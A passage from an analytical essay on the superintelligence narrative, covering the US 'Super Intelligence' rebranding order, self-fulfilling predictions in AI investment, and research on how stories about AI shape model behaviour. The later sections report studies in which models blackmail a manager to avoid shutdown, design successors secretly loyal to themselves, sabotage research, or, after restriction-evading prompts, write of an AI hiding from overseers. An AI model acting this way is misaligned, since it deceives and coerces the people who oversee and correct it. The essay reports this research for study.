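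Their critics mostly reject the idea that these views form a single bundle. In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a sociologist who once directed the World Transhumanist Association, replied that the theory resembles a conspiracy theory and leaves out left-wing transhumanists, who want public control of technology. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), objected that the label groups together people who disagree about important things.

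A shared ideology should help predict what its holders want. Yudkowsky wants to stop the building of superintelligence, Kurzweil wants to merge with it, and Altman sells its forerunners. Someone who knew only that all three belonged to the bundle could not have predicted these differences. Effective altruists have also given a great deal of money to malaria nets, which neither require nor promise a utopia. The members do seem to share a belief that superintelligence is possible and would matter more than almost anything else. That belief explains why they all pay superintelligence so much attention, but people who hold it can support opposite policies.

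Gebru and Torres point out that a system meant to do everything is harder to test than one meant to read X-rays. This is true whatever the system's builders think about the far future.

### The United States changes the name

Donald Trump adopted the word "superintelligence" without adopting any of these philosophies. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the change to July 2025, when Trump complained, "I don't like the name artificial anything." That December he suggested "supreme intelligence". On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that all US documents would say "Super Intelligence", or SI, and added, "Let's see if I have any power." He also held a poll on his social network, Truth Social. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super" beat "superior"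 with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order that followed cites no other consultation.

Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14434, on 29 September, the same day AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law". It adds that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the rule applies. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for the change.

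The executive order changes very little in law. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order also takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that, for goals set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, so it would seem to include an email spam filter.

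A new legal definition may follow. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one for Congress and say whether the statutes on AI should also change. Until then, Dickey (2026) warns in *AI by any other name?*, organisations must work with both terms, which won't always cover the same systems.

The order gives a technical reason for the change, stating that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old name came into use in 1955 with the computer scientist John McCarthy's proposal for a research workshop. Trump gave the UN a simpler reason, saying that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "fake" (Schwartz, 2026, *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*). The technical reason is fair for the strongest systems, since McCarthy could hardly have foreseen a machine that solves famous open problems in mathematics. But the order applies the new name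 to the weakest systems too.

Public relations probably mattered too. Axios' *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (2026) describes the new name as part of an effort by politicians and executives to counter the public backlash against AI and data centres. eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) cites the marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé, who thinks the White House is genuinely worried that the backlash could slow economic growth and let China take the lead. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents said "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". That gap may narrow, since people rarely welcome a new name in its first week.

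Ten weeks later, agencies were still mixing the terms. In a Newsweek report of 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found that officials were mostly complying. But the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to protect the AI supply chain, describes it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. When the Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. The order sets no deadline, so these pages may not break any rule.

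The confusion over terms is also political. Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying it. In November, while a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the country, a reporter asked whether AI might be responsible, and the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, replied, "We call it ‘SI’ around here, remember." Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit SpaceXSI. Representatives of other companies told Axios that they would use the new term with the president and federal agencies but didn't expect it to spread much further.

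### What happens to a word for something nobody has built

Before the order, "superintelligence" referred to something that did not yet exist, and people argued about whether and when it would come. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls it "an existing term of art", and Blazakis (2026), in *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*, uses it in much the same sense as Bostrom. The order gives the name to everything that was already AI, so in the official vocabulary superintelligence now exists.

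The order's use of the term makes forecasts harder to interpret. If someone said in 2025 that there was a 30% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030, a careless scorer could use the order's definition, conclude that the event had already happened, and mark the forecast as badly underconfident. A company can also tell a federal customer that it sells super intelligence without claiming that its product is smarter than any person.

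Loose use of the word "superintelligence" harms warnings more than sales talk. On 23 September, the day after Trump's UN speech, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on a proposal by two progressive members of Congress to ban a future kind of machine that they consider too dangerous to build. Someone who has learned the word from federal websites could think they want to ban chatbots, or even spam filters. Lawmakers can write a definition into the bill, which should let courts interpret the ban correctly, but voters who see only the headline may still misunderstand it.

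Representative Ted Lieu of California proposed a way to keep the older meaning of "super intelligence." He said that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it. Officials who call today's systems super intelligence no longer have a separate word for the moment when machines surpass people, and his rule would preserve one.

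The order also moves the turning point of the story. Vinge and Kurzweil put it in the future, where people could still prepare for it, hurry it or prevent it, but in the order "a new era of Super Intelligence" has already begun. Altman also said that we were in the singularity, but nobody had to repeat his claim, whereas federal employees have to use the government's term. They may do so without expecting any more of the machines than before, so their use of it is weak evidence that the American state now believes in superintelligence. Plans that make sense only if such machines are coming would be better evidence. The name of the "Super Intelligence Force" that Carter (2026) describes in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* is not enough, but the force itself might provide such evidence, since the director of national intelligence leads it and the vice president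 and treasury secretary belong to it.

### How American is the story?

Geraci's comparisons of the United States with Japan and India somewhat support his view that the wish to copy minds into machines comes from the apocalyptic tradition. In *Spiritual Robots* (2006), he contrasted American enthusiasts, who hope to leave their bodies, with Japanese roboticists, who prefer to build humanoid machines that live among people. He connected the Japanese preference with Shinto and Buddhism, which find the sacred in the natural world, and the American one with the Christian hope of escape from a fallen world. In India, where he spent time with scientists in Bangalore, he found that the promise of uploaded minds had much less influence and that Hindu practice and national development mattered more. He also saw the American story beginning to spread there.

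The three countries differ in more ways than religion. Japan's manufacturers had become world leaders in industrial robots, which could by itself explain a liking for machines with bodies. Japanese writers have also imagined minds without fixed bodies. In Masamune Shirow's manga *Ghost in the Shell* (1989), a policewoman merges her mind with an intelligence born in the computer network.

Cave and Dihal's collection *Imagining AI* (2023) covers many places, including China, Japan, India, Latin America and Africa. Its contributors show that people imagined intelligent machines long before anyone in Silicon Valley did. In the *Liezi*, an old Chinese text, a craftsman presents a king with an artificial man so lifelike that it flirts with the king's concubines. The king is furious until the craftsman takes it apart. But the artificial man does not build a better one, so the tale contains nothing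 like an intelligence explosion. Recent stories are weaker evidence of independent invention, because Hollywood exports its films almost everywhere.

Surveys can test some of the stereotypes. For a study of attitudes to robots published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recruited about half of their participants from online communities of people interested in Sony's robot dog. Katja Grace and colleagues compared the AI researchers they surveyed in 2016 by region. In 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked the public whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and in 2025 the Pew Research Center asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI.

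| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | 467 people in seven countries | Americans the most positive about robots, Japanese less positive than the stereotype |
| Grace and colleagues | 352 AI researchers | Even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply: 30 years away for Asians, 74 for North Americans |
| Ipsos | 23,685 adults in 32 countries | More benefits than drawbacks: 83% in China, 39% in the United States |
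| Pew | more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries | More concerned than excited: about 50% in the United States, 16% in South Korea |

The researchers' answers are the strongest evidence against the idea that only Americans expect machines to overtake people soon, since Asian respondents expected it more than forty years earlier than North Americans did. The two public polls were not about this, and someone in Shanghai can like AI products without expecting a superintelligence. Ipsos's respondents in China were also more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The polls do suggest that dread of AI is more common in the United States, which produced most of the famous warnings, but Americans may simply fear for their jobs.

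Bing Song, who edited the collection *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), argues that Chinese philosophers are calmer about machines cleverer than people because Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers never set human beings so sharply above the rest of nature and regarded constant change as normal. This may well be true of philosophers, but Chinese executives can sound much like Altman. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has made AGI his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to a superintelligence that improves itself. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, published a month earlier, is by contrast mainly about getting factories, hospitals and schools to use AI. Both the pursuit of superintelligence and the spread of practical AI have powerful supporters in China, as they do in the United States.

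### Other stories about the same machines

The best-known rival story came from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They argued that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and spreading those products through the economy are separate steps that each take time. Factory owners needed about forty years to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. A hospital likewise has to test a new system, insure it and change its own routines, however capable the system is.

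Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence is not the thing to worry about. Their concern is power, the ability to change the world, which people have always gained through tools. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI. They recommend policies that build resilience, such as stronger cyber defences, instead of trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands.

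Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI is also a story, with managers, workers and regulators as its main characters and no single turning point. It gives authority to the institutions that already regulate medicines and cars, and to the scholars who study how technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Anyone can test these predictions, but they are incomplete as forecasts because they have no deadline or probability.

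Their predictions have a mixed record so far. They expected AI's small effects on employment and GDP, but its results in mathematics came far sooner than most people thought possible. For now, they can reasonably answer that proving theorems is not the same as changing an economy. That answer would no longer be reasonable if AI took over most AI research while companies still changed slowly, because the danger would then come from inside the laboratories, which can use a new model without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to approve it.

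In a later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean harmless or unimportant. In November 2025 they published a joint article with members of the team behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that if companies built and deployed one in 2027, the world would not be normal. They still disagreed about how likely this was. But they had agreed on a test of their opposing accounts, which they could not have done by calling each other's account a myth.

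Feminist writers challenge an older part of the singularity story, the promise of salvation. In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985), Donna Haraway used the cyborg, part human and part machine, to imagine a future without a lost paradise or a final salvation. She wrote that the cyborg "would not recognize the Garden of Eden". N. Katherine Hayles opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with her alarm at Moravec's plan to move minds into computers. She argued that information always needs some physical form and that human thought depends on having a human body. If she is right, Kurzweil's promise of immortality is doubtful, but Good's argument is unaffected because a machine can design better machines without being a copy of a person.

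In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought. They reject the choice between slaves and masters, and ask how people might treat machines as relatives, with duties on both sides. Kite extends the question to the stones and metals used to make computers, and to the land they came from. The essay gives no date for the singularity, so nobody can score it as a forecast, and most of its advice would apply to ordinary software. It gives authority to communities with long practice in respecting nonhuman beings. Those communities would still need engineers, because it is unwise to trust a machine that may be deceptive without some way to check.

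Stories about the singularity rarely include the people who prepare the data for AI. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train its systems to avoid such material. Several told him that the work had caused them lasting psychological harm.

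## How predictions change what they predict

Unlike a forecast of rain, a prediction about people can change what they do. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They all hurry to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps that much cash. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In a footnote he described the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating prediction, which fails because people react to it.

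People now use "self-fulfilling" more loosely than Merton did. In the looser sense, a prediction is partly self-fulfilling if people who believe it make it come true in 2035 instead of 2050.

Merton also warned that the outcome can mislead people, because after the bank fails, whoever started the rumour can say he was right all along. Similarly, if superintelligence arrived in 2030 after investors had spent trillions of dollars because they expected it then, the forecasters would deserve credit for accuracy. But their accuracy wouldn't show that it would have arrived in 2030 without the money.

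### How a promise becomes an obligation

The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente studied how such beliefs affect technology in *Promising Technology* (1993). In 2006 he, Mads Borup, Nik Brown and Kornelia Konrad reviewed what had become a small field, the sociology of expectations. The process they describe runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone promises that a technology will do something valuable.
2. People who believe the promise give it money and time.
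3. Those who accepted the money now owe results, and those who gave it make plans that depend on them.
4. To meet these obligations people do the work, which makes the promise more likely to come true.

The obligations keep people working after their enthusiasm has faded. A company that has hired 500 engineers and signed contracts with customers can't easily stop if its chief executive starts to have doubts.

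Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, taking the number from about 60 to 65,000. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years.

Moore's observation became a schedule the industry had to keep, because no company makes chips entirely by itself. Firms that made lenses for printing circuits had to decide years ahead how fine the lines should be, and computer makers designed products for chips that did not yet exist. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps of what each future generation of chips would need and when. A supplier that was a year late could lose its customers, so each company worked towards the date it expected the others to meet. Moore later called his law a self-fulfilling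 prophecy.

Thorstad's figures on chip research show that the companies spent a lot to keep the promise. Without a shared timetable, some might have decided much earlier that smaller chips weren't worth the cost.

But it is hard to tell how much the prediction contributed. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues examined 62 technologies, including chemicals and solar panels, and found that the costs of many had fallen at fairly steady exponential rates. Most of these technologies had no famous law that their makers could use as a target rate of improvement. Chips might therefore have improved steadily without Moore's prediction, though perhaps not as quickly.

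### What belief can and cannot change

A prediction can bring its own date closer. Suppose that building a superintelligence would take $1,000 billion of research and that investors could together spend up to $200 billion a year. The share of this they spend equals the share of them who believe it will work.

| Investors who believe | Yearly spending | Time needed if it is possible | Time needed if it is impossible |
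|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | 50 years | never |
| 25% | $50 billion | 20 years | never |
| 50% | $100 billion | 10 years | never |
| 100% | $200 billion | 5 years | never |

In a simple example, a superintelligent machine is twenty years away because only a quarter of investors believe in it. A forecaster then announces that it is ten years away. This is wrong at the time, but if she persuades another quarter of the investors, spending doubles and her forecast becomes correct. A forecast of two years could not have come true this way, because the work takes five years even if every investor believes. In reality, doubling the money rarely halves the wait, because experiments take time and good researchers are scarce.

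Belief can hasten or delay an event only if the event is possible. In the 1870s John Keely of Philadelphia persuaded investors that he had discovered a new force that could drive engines with almost no fuel. They supported him for about a quarter of a century. Their money paid for a company, staff and impressive demonstrations, but it could not produce the new force. After Keely died in 1898, investigators found compressed-air equipment under his laboratory.

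Chipmakers also ran into a limit of this kind. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade. Its engineers and customers believed this and planned for it, but the chips got too hot, and speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz. Companies kept fitting more components onto chips because that was still physically possible.

Investors' confidence is therefore poor evidence that a technology is possible, since Keely's investors were confident too. Intermediate results are better evidence than funding, such as an engine that runs for a month in someone else's laboratory.

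### Money that depends on the prediction

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over his AI company xAI in February 2026. When it applied in May to sell shares to the public, it presented itself largely as an AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that SpaceX said it had found the largest such market in human history. A total addressable market is the revenue a company would earn if it won every possible customer. SpaceX put its total at $28.5 trillion, roughly what the United States produces in a year. AI accounted for $26.5 trillion of that, including $22.7 trillion for business software.

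SpaceX's AI business took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX公布招股书，目标估值高达2万亿美元* (2026). At that rate, it would take in about $3.3 billion a year, or one eight-thousandth of the market SpaceX described. SpaceX still invested $7.7 billion in AI equipment and buildings that quarter, more than in its rockets and satellite internet service combined.

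SpaceX plans to launch satellites that run AI in orbit "as early as 2028", which sets no deadline. The company has also written its vision of the future into Musk's pay package. He could receive up to $737 billion if he meets conditions that include a market value of $7.5 trillion, large data centres in orbit and a permanent colony of a million people on Mars. However, SpaceX warns investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) not to rely too heavily on its estimates of market size. Companies routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what Musk believes.

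Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, or about $45 billion over the three years after the filing. This is a large-scale example of van Lente's third step. Anthropic's promise to pay lets SpaceX build data centres, and with that computing power promised in return, Anthropic can plan larger models.

Anthropic has made many more commitments of this kind. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in its November filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, 47% more than in the quarter before. How long it would take to bring in $895 billion in revenue depends greatly on how fast it grows.

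| Growth per quarter | Time until total revenue reaches $895 billion |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 13 years |
| 10% | under 5 years |
| 47% | about 2 years |

Anthropic also has other costs, so these times are too short. It can probably keep its commitments only if its models become much more useful or reach many more customers. The commitments therefore depend on a prediction and give Anthropic a strong reason to make it come true.

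The Bank of England worries about what happens if AI doesn't develop as predicted. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. The chip maker's sales then rise, which makes AI look like a better investment, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

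Expecting AI to disappoint can also be self-fulfilling, like the rumour that ruins Merton's bank. If lenders began to doubt that AI would be profitable, they would charge more interest or refuse to lend. AI companies would have to cancel data centres, their next models would come later, and the doubters would seem to have been right. Unlike the bank, however, an AI company with paying customers could survive on their money, although it would grow more slowly.

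### The fear of losing a race

Some people who expect superintelligence fund its development because they fear someone else will build it first. Suppose two companies could each build it by 2040 without rushing, neither could build it before 2031, and neither wants it sooner except to beat the other. If each tries to finish a year before it expects the other to, one plans for 2039, the other for 2038, and so on until both are aiming for 2031.

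The race can even be imaginary. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one, but by 1942 the Germans had given up on building one during the war. Allied investigators had good evidence of this by late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but nearly everyone else carried on. By then, the project that had grown out of this fear had laboratories, factories and careers that no longer depended on it.

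In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless, and that commercial competition makes the risks worse. In his November essay, he admits that Anthropic can influence other companies more when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei also tries to use competition to spread caution. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain their reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since companies compete hard for researchers. But his evidence is his own experience, and a company can copy a rival's safety practice while still trying to build better models than the rival's.

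### "Deep hype"

Technology companies often promise too much, and the excitement usually fades within a few years. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI is different because its promoters promise to transform civilisation without saying when. He calls this "deep hype". Nobody can check such a promise now, so investors aren't disappointed and keep paying.

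Belsunces Gonçalves argues that vagueness helps the promoters of AGI, who disagree about what it is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define it by profit rather than intelligence, as a system that earns at least $100 billion. Drawing on van Lente, Belsunces Gonçalves argues that a technology with many possible uses survives disappointment more easily because its promoters can switch to another use. He adds that investors encourage founders to overpromise. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest private funding round for a technology start-up, although there was no agreed definition of AGI.

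The argument also relies on Belsunces Gonçalves's much stronger claim that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". He cites researchers who think that today's methods can never produce AGI, but also others who think language models have already achieved it. Their disagreement is not evidence that AGI is impossible.

Results since 2025 in mathematics and AI research have made this premise much harder to defend. Altman's January 2025 prediction that AI agents would soon join the workforce, which Belsunces Gonçalves lists among the shifting claims about dates, has proved fairly accurate. The premise could still be true, since AI doesn't match people across most kinds of mental work. But someone who believed it in 2025 had little reason to expect such progress, while someone who thought AGI was feasible had reason to expect it.

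The premise also conflicts with another part of the account. Belsunces Gonçalves says that these fictions help bring into being technologies that don't exist yet, but they can do that only for technologies that are possible. If AGI is possible, deep hype could make it arrive sooner, as in Moore's case. If it is impossible, investors will lose their money, as Keely's did.

His claims about vagueness and power don't depend on the premise. A company can use a vague promise to avoid questions about who should control a technology, even if the technology works. Researchers could test whether AI investors care about results. If progress stopped for two or three years and they kept investing, his theory would look right. So far the test is difficult because the money and the results have grown together. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, and customers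 paid most of that for what its models could already do.

### Warnings meant to defeat themselves

People who warn about superintelligence often hope people will heed their warnings and prove them wrong. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, later proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's members think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. They propose slowing research, making AI laboratories more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, so the project's warnings have reached someone who could act on them.

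A successful warning is hard to tell from a false alarm. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January. The repairs fixed real faults. But countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, which suggests that the worst predictions were exaggerated. There may be no unprepared country to use for a similar check on predictions of superintelligence.

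The clearest response so far has been small. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called for a slowdown in September and later announced the six-week training delay. Lifland and his colleagues expect the delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

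The effect is so small because Anthropic stopped only one part of the work, and other companies haven't stopped at all. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the model they eventually train should be better than the one they would have started in November.

Lifland's group expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to do AI research. A waiting period directly interrupts recursive self-improvement with every new model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The group estimates that continuing it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would cause a median delay of about two weeks before AI can do all AI research, and about four weeks before AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei has proposed legally requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. If this requirement started in January 2027 and applied to every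 improvement, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

These are rough estimates from a model that underestimated how much AI progress would speed up this year. They also cover only the direct effects of a pause. The delay could be far longer if Anthropic's example persuaded its competitors to stop too. If they instead used the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic might feel less able to pause again.

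Warnings about superintelligence can also speed up its development, as Yudkowsky's apparently did by helping to bring about OpenAI. Someone who hears that a machine could end the world also learns that it could be extremely powerful, and may decide to build it first.

### Stories that machines learn from

In all these cases, people have to believe a prediction before it can affect anything. Predictions about AI can also affect AI even if nobody believes them, because companies train language models on enormous amounts of text that includes predictions and stories about AI. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, and in post-training, the company turns it into an assistant. A model trained on many stories in which AI deceives its makers may treat deceit as the likely next step when it plays an AI itself.

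Language models can reproduce these stories. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two long conversations that Shanahan had with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. When he used prompts that people had devised to get past its restrictions and asked for a story about its situation, the model wrote about an AI called Charlie that hides its true self from the organisation watching it. In the second conversation, it spoke as Maitreya, the future Buddha. The paper traces such material to scripture, science fiction, academic writing and online communities. Because Shanahan steered both conversations, they show what a model can draw on but not how it behaves in ordinary use.

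To find out whether such text changes behaviour, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. All four were trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. For one model, Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI. For two others, they added artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the total.

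They then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with a choice between two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the people responsible for the AI intended. Some of the situations came from predictions about superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, for example, an AI plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to people. Tice and colleagues turned this passage into a question where the model must design its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model instead of to people.

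The artificial documents described situations like those in the questions drawn from articles. Tice and colleagues wrote no such documents for the questions drawn from textbooks, so those questions test whether a lesson carried over to new situations.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
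| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, including on questions the added text didn't cover. The bad examples had a small effect on the article questions and none on the others. A model that guessed at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% doesn't mean the model had become consistently misaligned. The second row suggests that ordinary text about AI makes models behave somewhat worse. But Tice and colleagues removed neutral text about AI along with the frightening stories, so the result can't show that the stories caused the change.

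All four models then went through the same post-training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given extra good examples. The model given extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which does not fit well with the idea that stories about bad AI simply produce bad AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it because it represents that behaviour more clearly. However, when they added the bad examples only late in pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

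The good examples lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The examples worked nearly as well when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of pretraining. They did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

### Teaching Claude with stories

Anthropic had a practical reason to study the same question. In 2025 its researchers put AI models in invented dilemmas, and some models chose blackmail. In one dilemma, an AI working for a company learns from emails that a manager called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked why Claude sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

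They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which gave it little guidance on how to act on its own. They think it therefore fell back on its pretraining and treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude behaved considerably worse when the AI had a different name. This supports their explanation, since a model playing a different character would rely less on what it had learned about being Claude.

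Researchers tried to change what a model expected of an AI by training it on invented stories in which AI systems behaved well, along with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The most effective version of this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

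Other kinds of training data reduced misbehaviour more efficiently than stories did. In another set of experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of them to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The model trained on that dataset also did better on a broader test of behaviour. The ethical reasons a model learns may therefore matter more than whether the AI in a story is a hero or a villain.

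Kutasov and colleagues don't know what made the stories work. They wrote many of them to show an AI with good "mental health", such as one that sets boundaries and stays calm, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked just as well.

### From these models to the strongest ones

These experiments show that text about AI can change how a model behaves, but not how large the effect is in the most advanced systems. Tice and colleagues used models that couldn't carry out long tasks and were roughly as capable as ones Meta released in 2023. The models chose between two written answers, and an AI that picks the honest answer may still behave badly when it has tools and a difficult goal. Training was also too expensive to repeat, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

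Stories might matter more in the strongest systems, because earlier research cited by Tice and colleagues found that larger models returned more readily to what they had learned in pretraining. But AI companies now do far more post-training than these experiments included, and that could overwrite much of what models learned from the stories.

Kutasov and colleagues worked with much more capable models, but these were already old when they published. They chose them partly because the models had finished pretraining before Anthropic publicly described the blackmail test. A newer model might have read about the test and known which answer the researchers wanted. Anthropic has used the new methods in every model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail or the other bad options in these tests. It also changed other parts of the training, so the improvement can't be credited to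 the stories alone. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 show that doing well on the blackmail test did not ensure good behaviour elsewhere.

The experiments give little support for the idea that researchers and novelists should stop describing dangerous AI in case a model learns from their descriptions. In Tice and colleagues' study, adding examples of AI behaving well while leaving all the warnings in place worked much better than removing most text about AI. AI companies choose their models' training data, so they can add such examples without asking anyone to keep quiet about the danger.

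## What the story has done to public debate and law

Other critics want less talk of superintelligence because they think it draws attention away from the harm AI does now. James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, argues this in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. While people argue about whether a future machine will kill everyone, he writes, they are not discussing Amazon warehouse workers, whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, or the low-paid workers who label disturbing material for AI. He thinks money and regulation follow attention. He also thinks talk of superintelligence benefits companies by making them seem indispensable and making ordinary rules look trivial next to extinction.

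His charge combines three claims that people can test separately:

1. People, newspapers and governments have limited attention for AI.
2. Talk of superintelligence takes a large share of it.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention, money or regulation than they otherwise would.

Total attention to the dangers of AI can grow, but O'Sullivan assumes it is fixed when he writes that every moment spent on controlling future AI "is a moment not spent" on people whom algorithms harm today. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, 90 of them about present harms. After ChatGPT comes out, it runs 200 a year, 140 of them about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 90% to 70%, but readers get 50 more articles about them.

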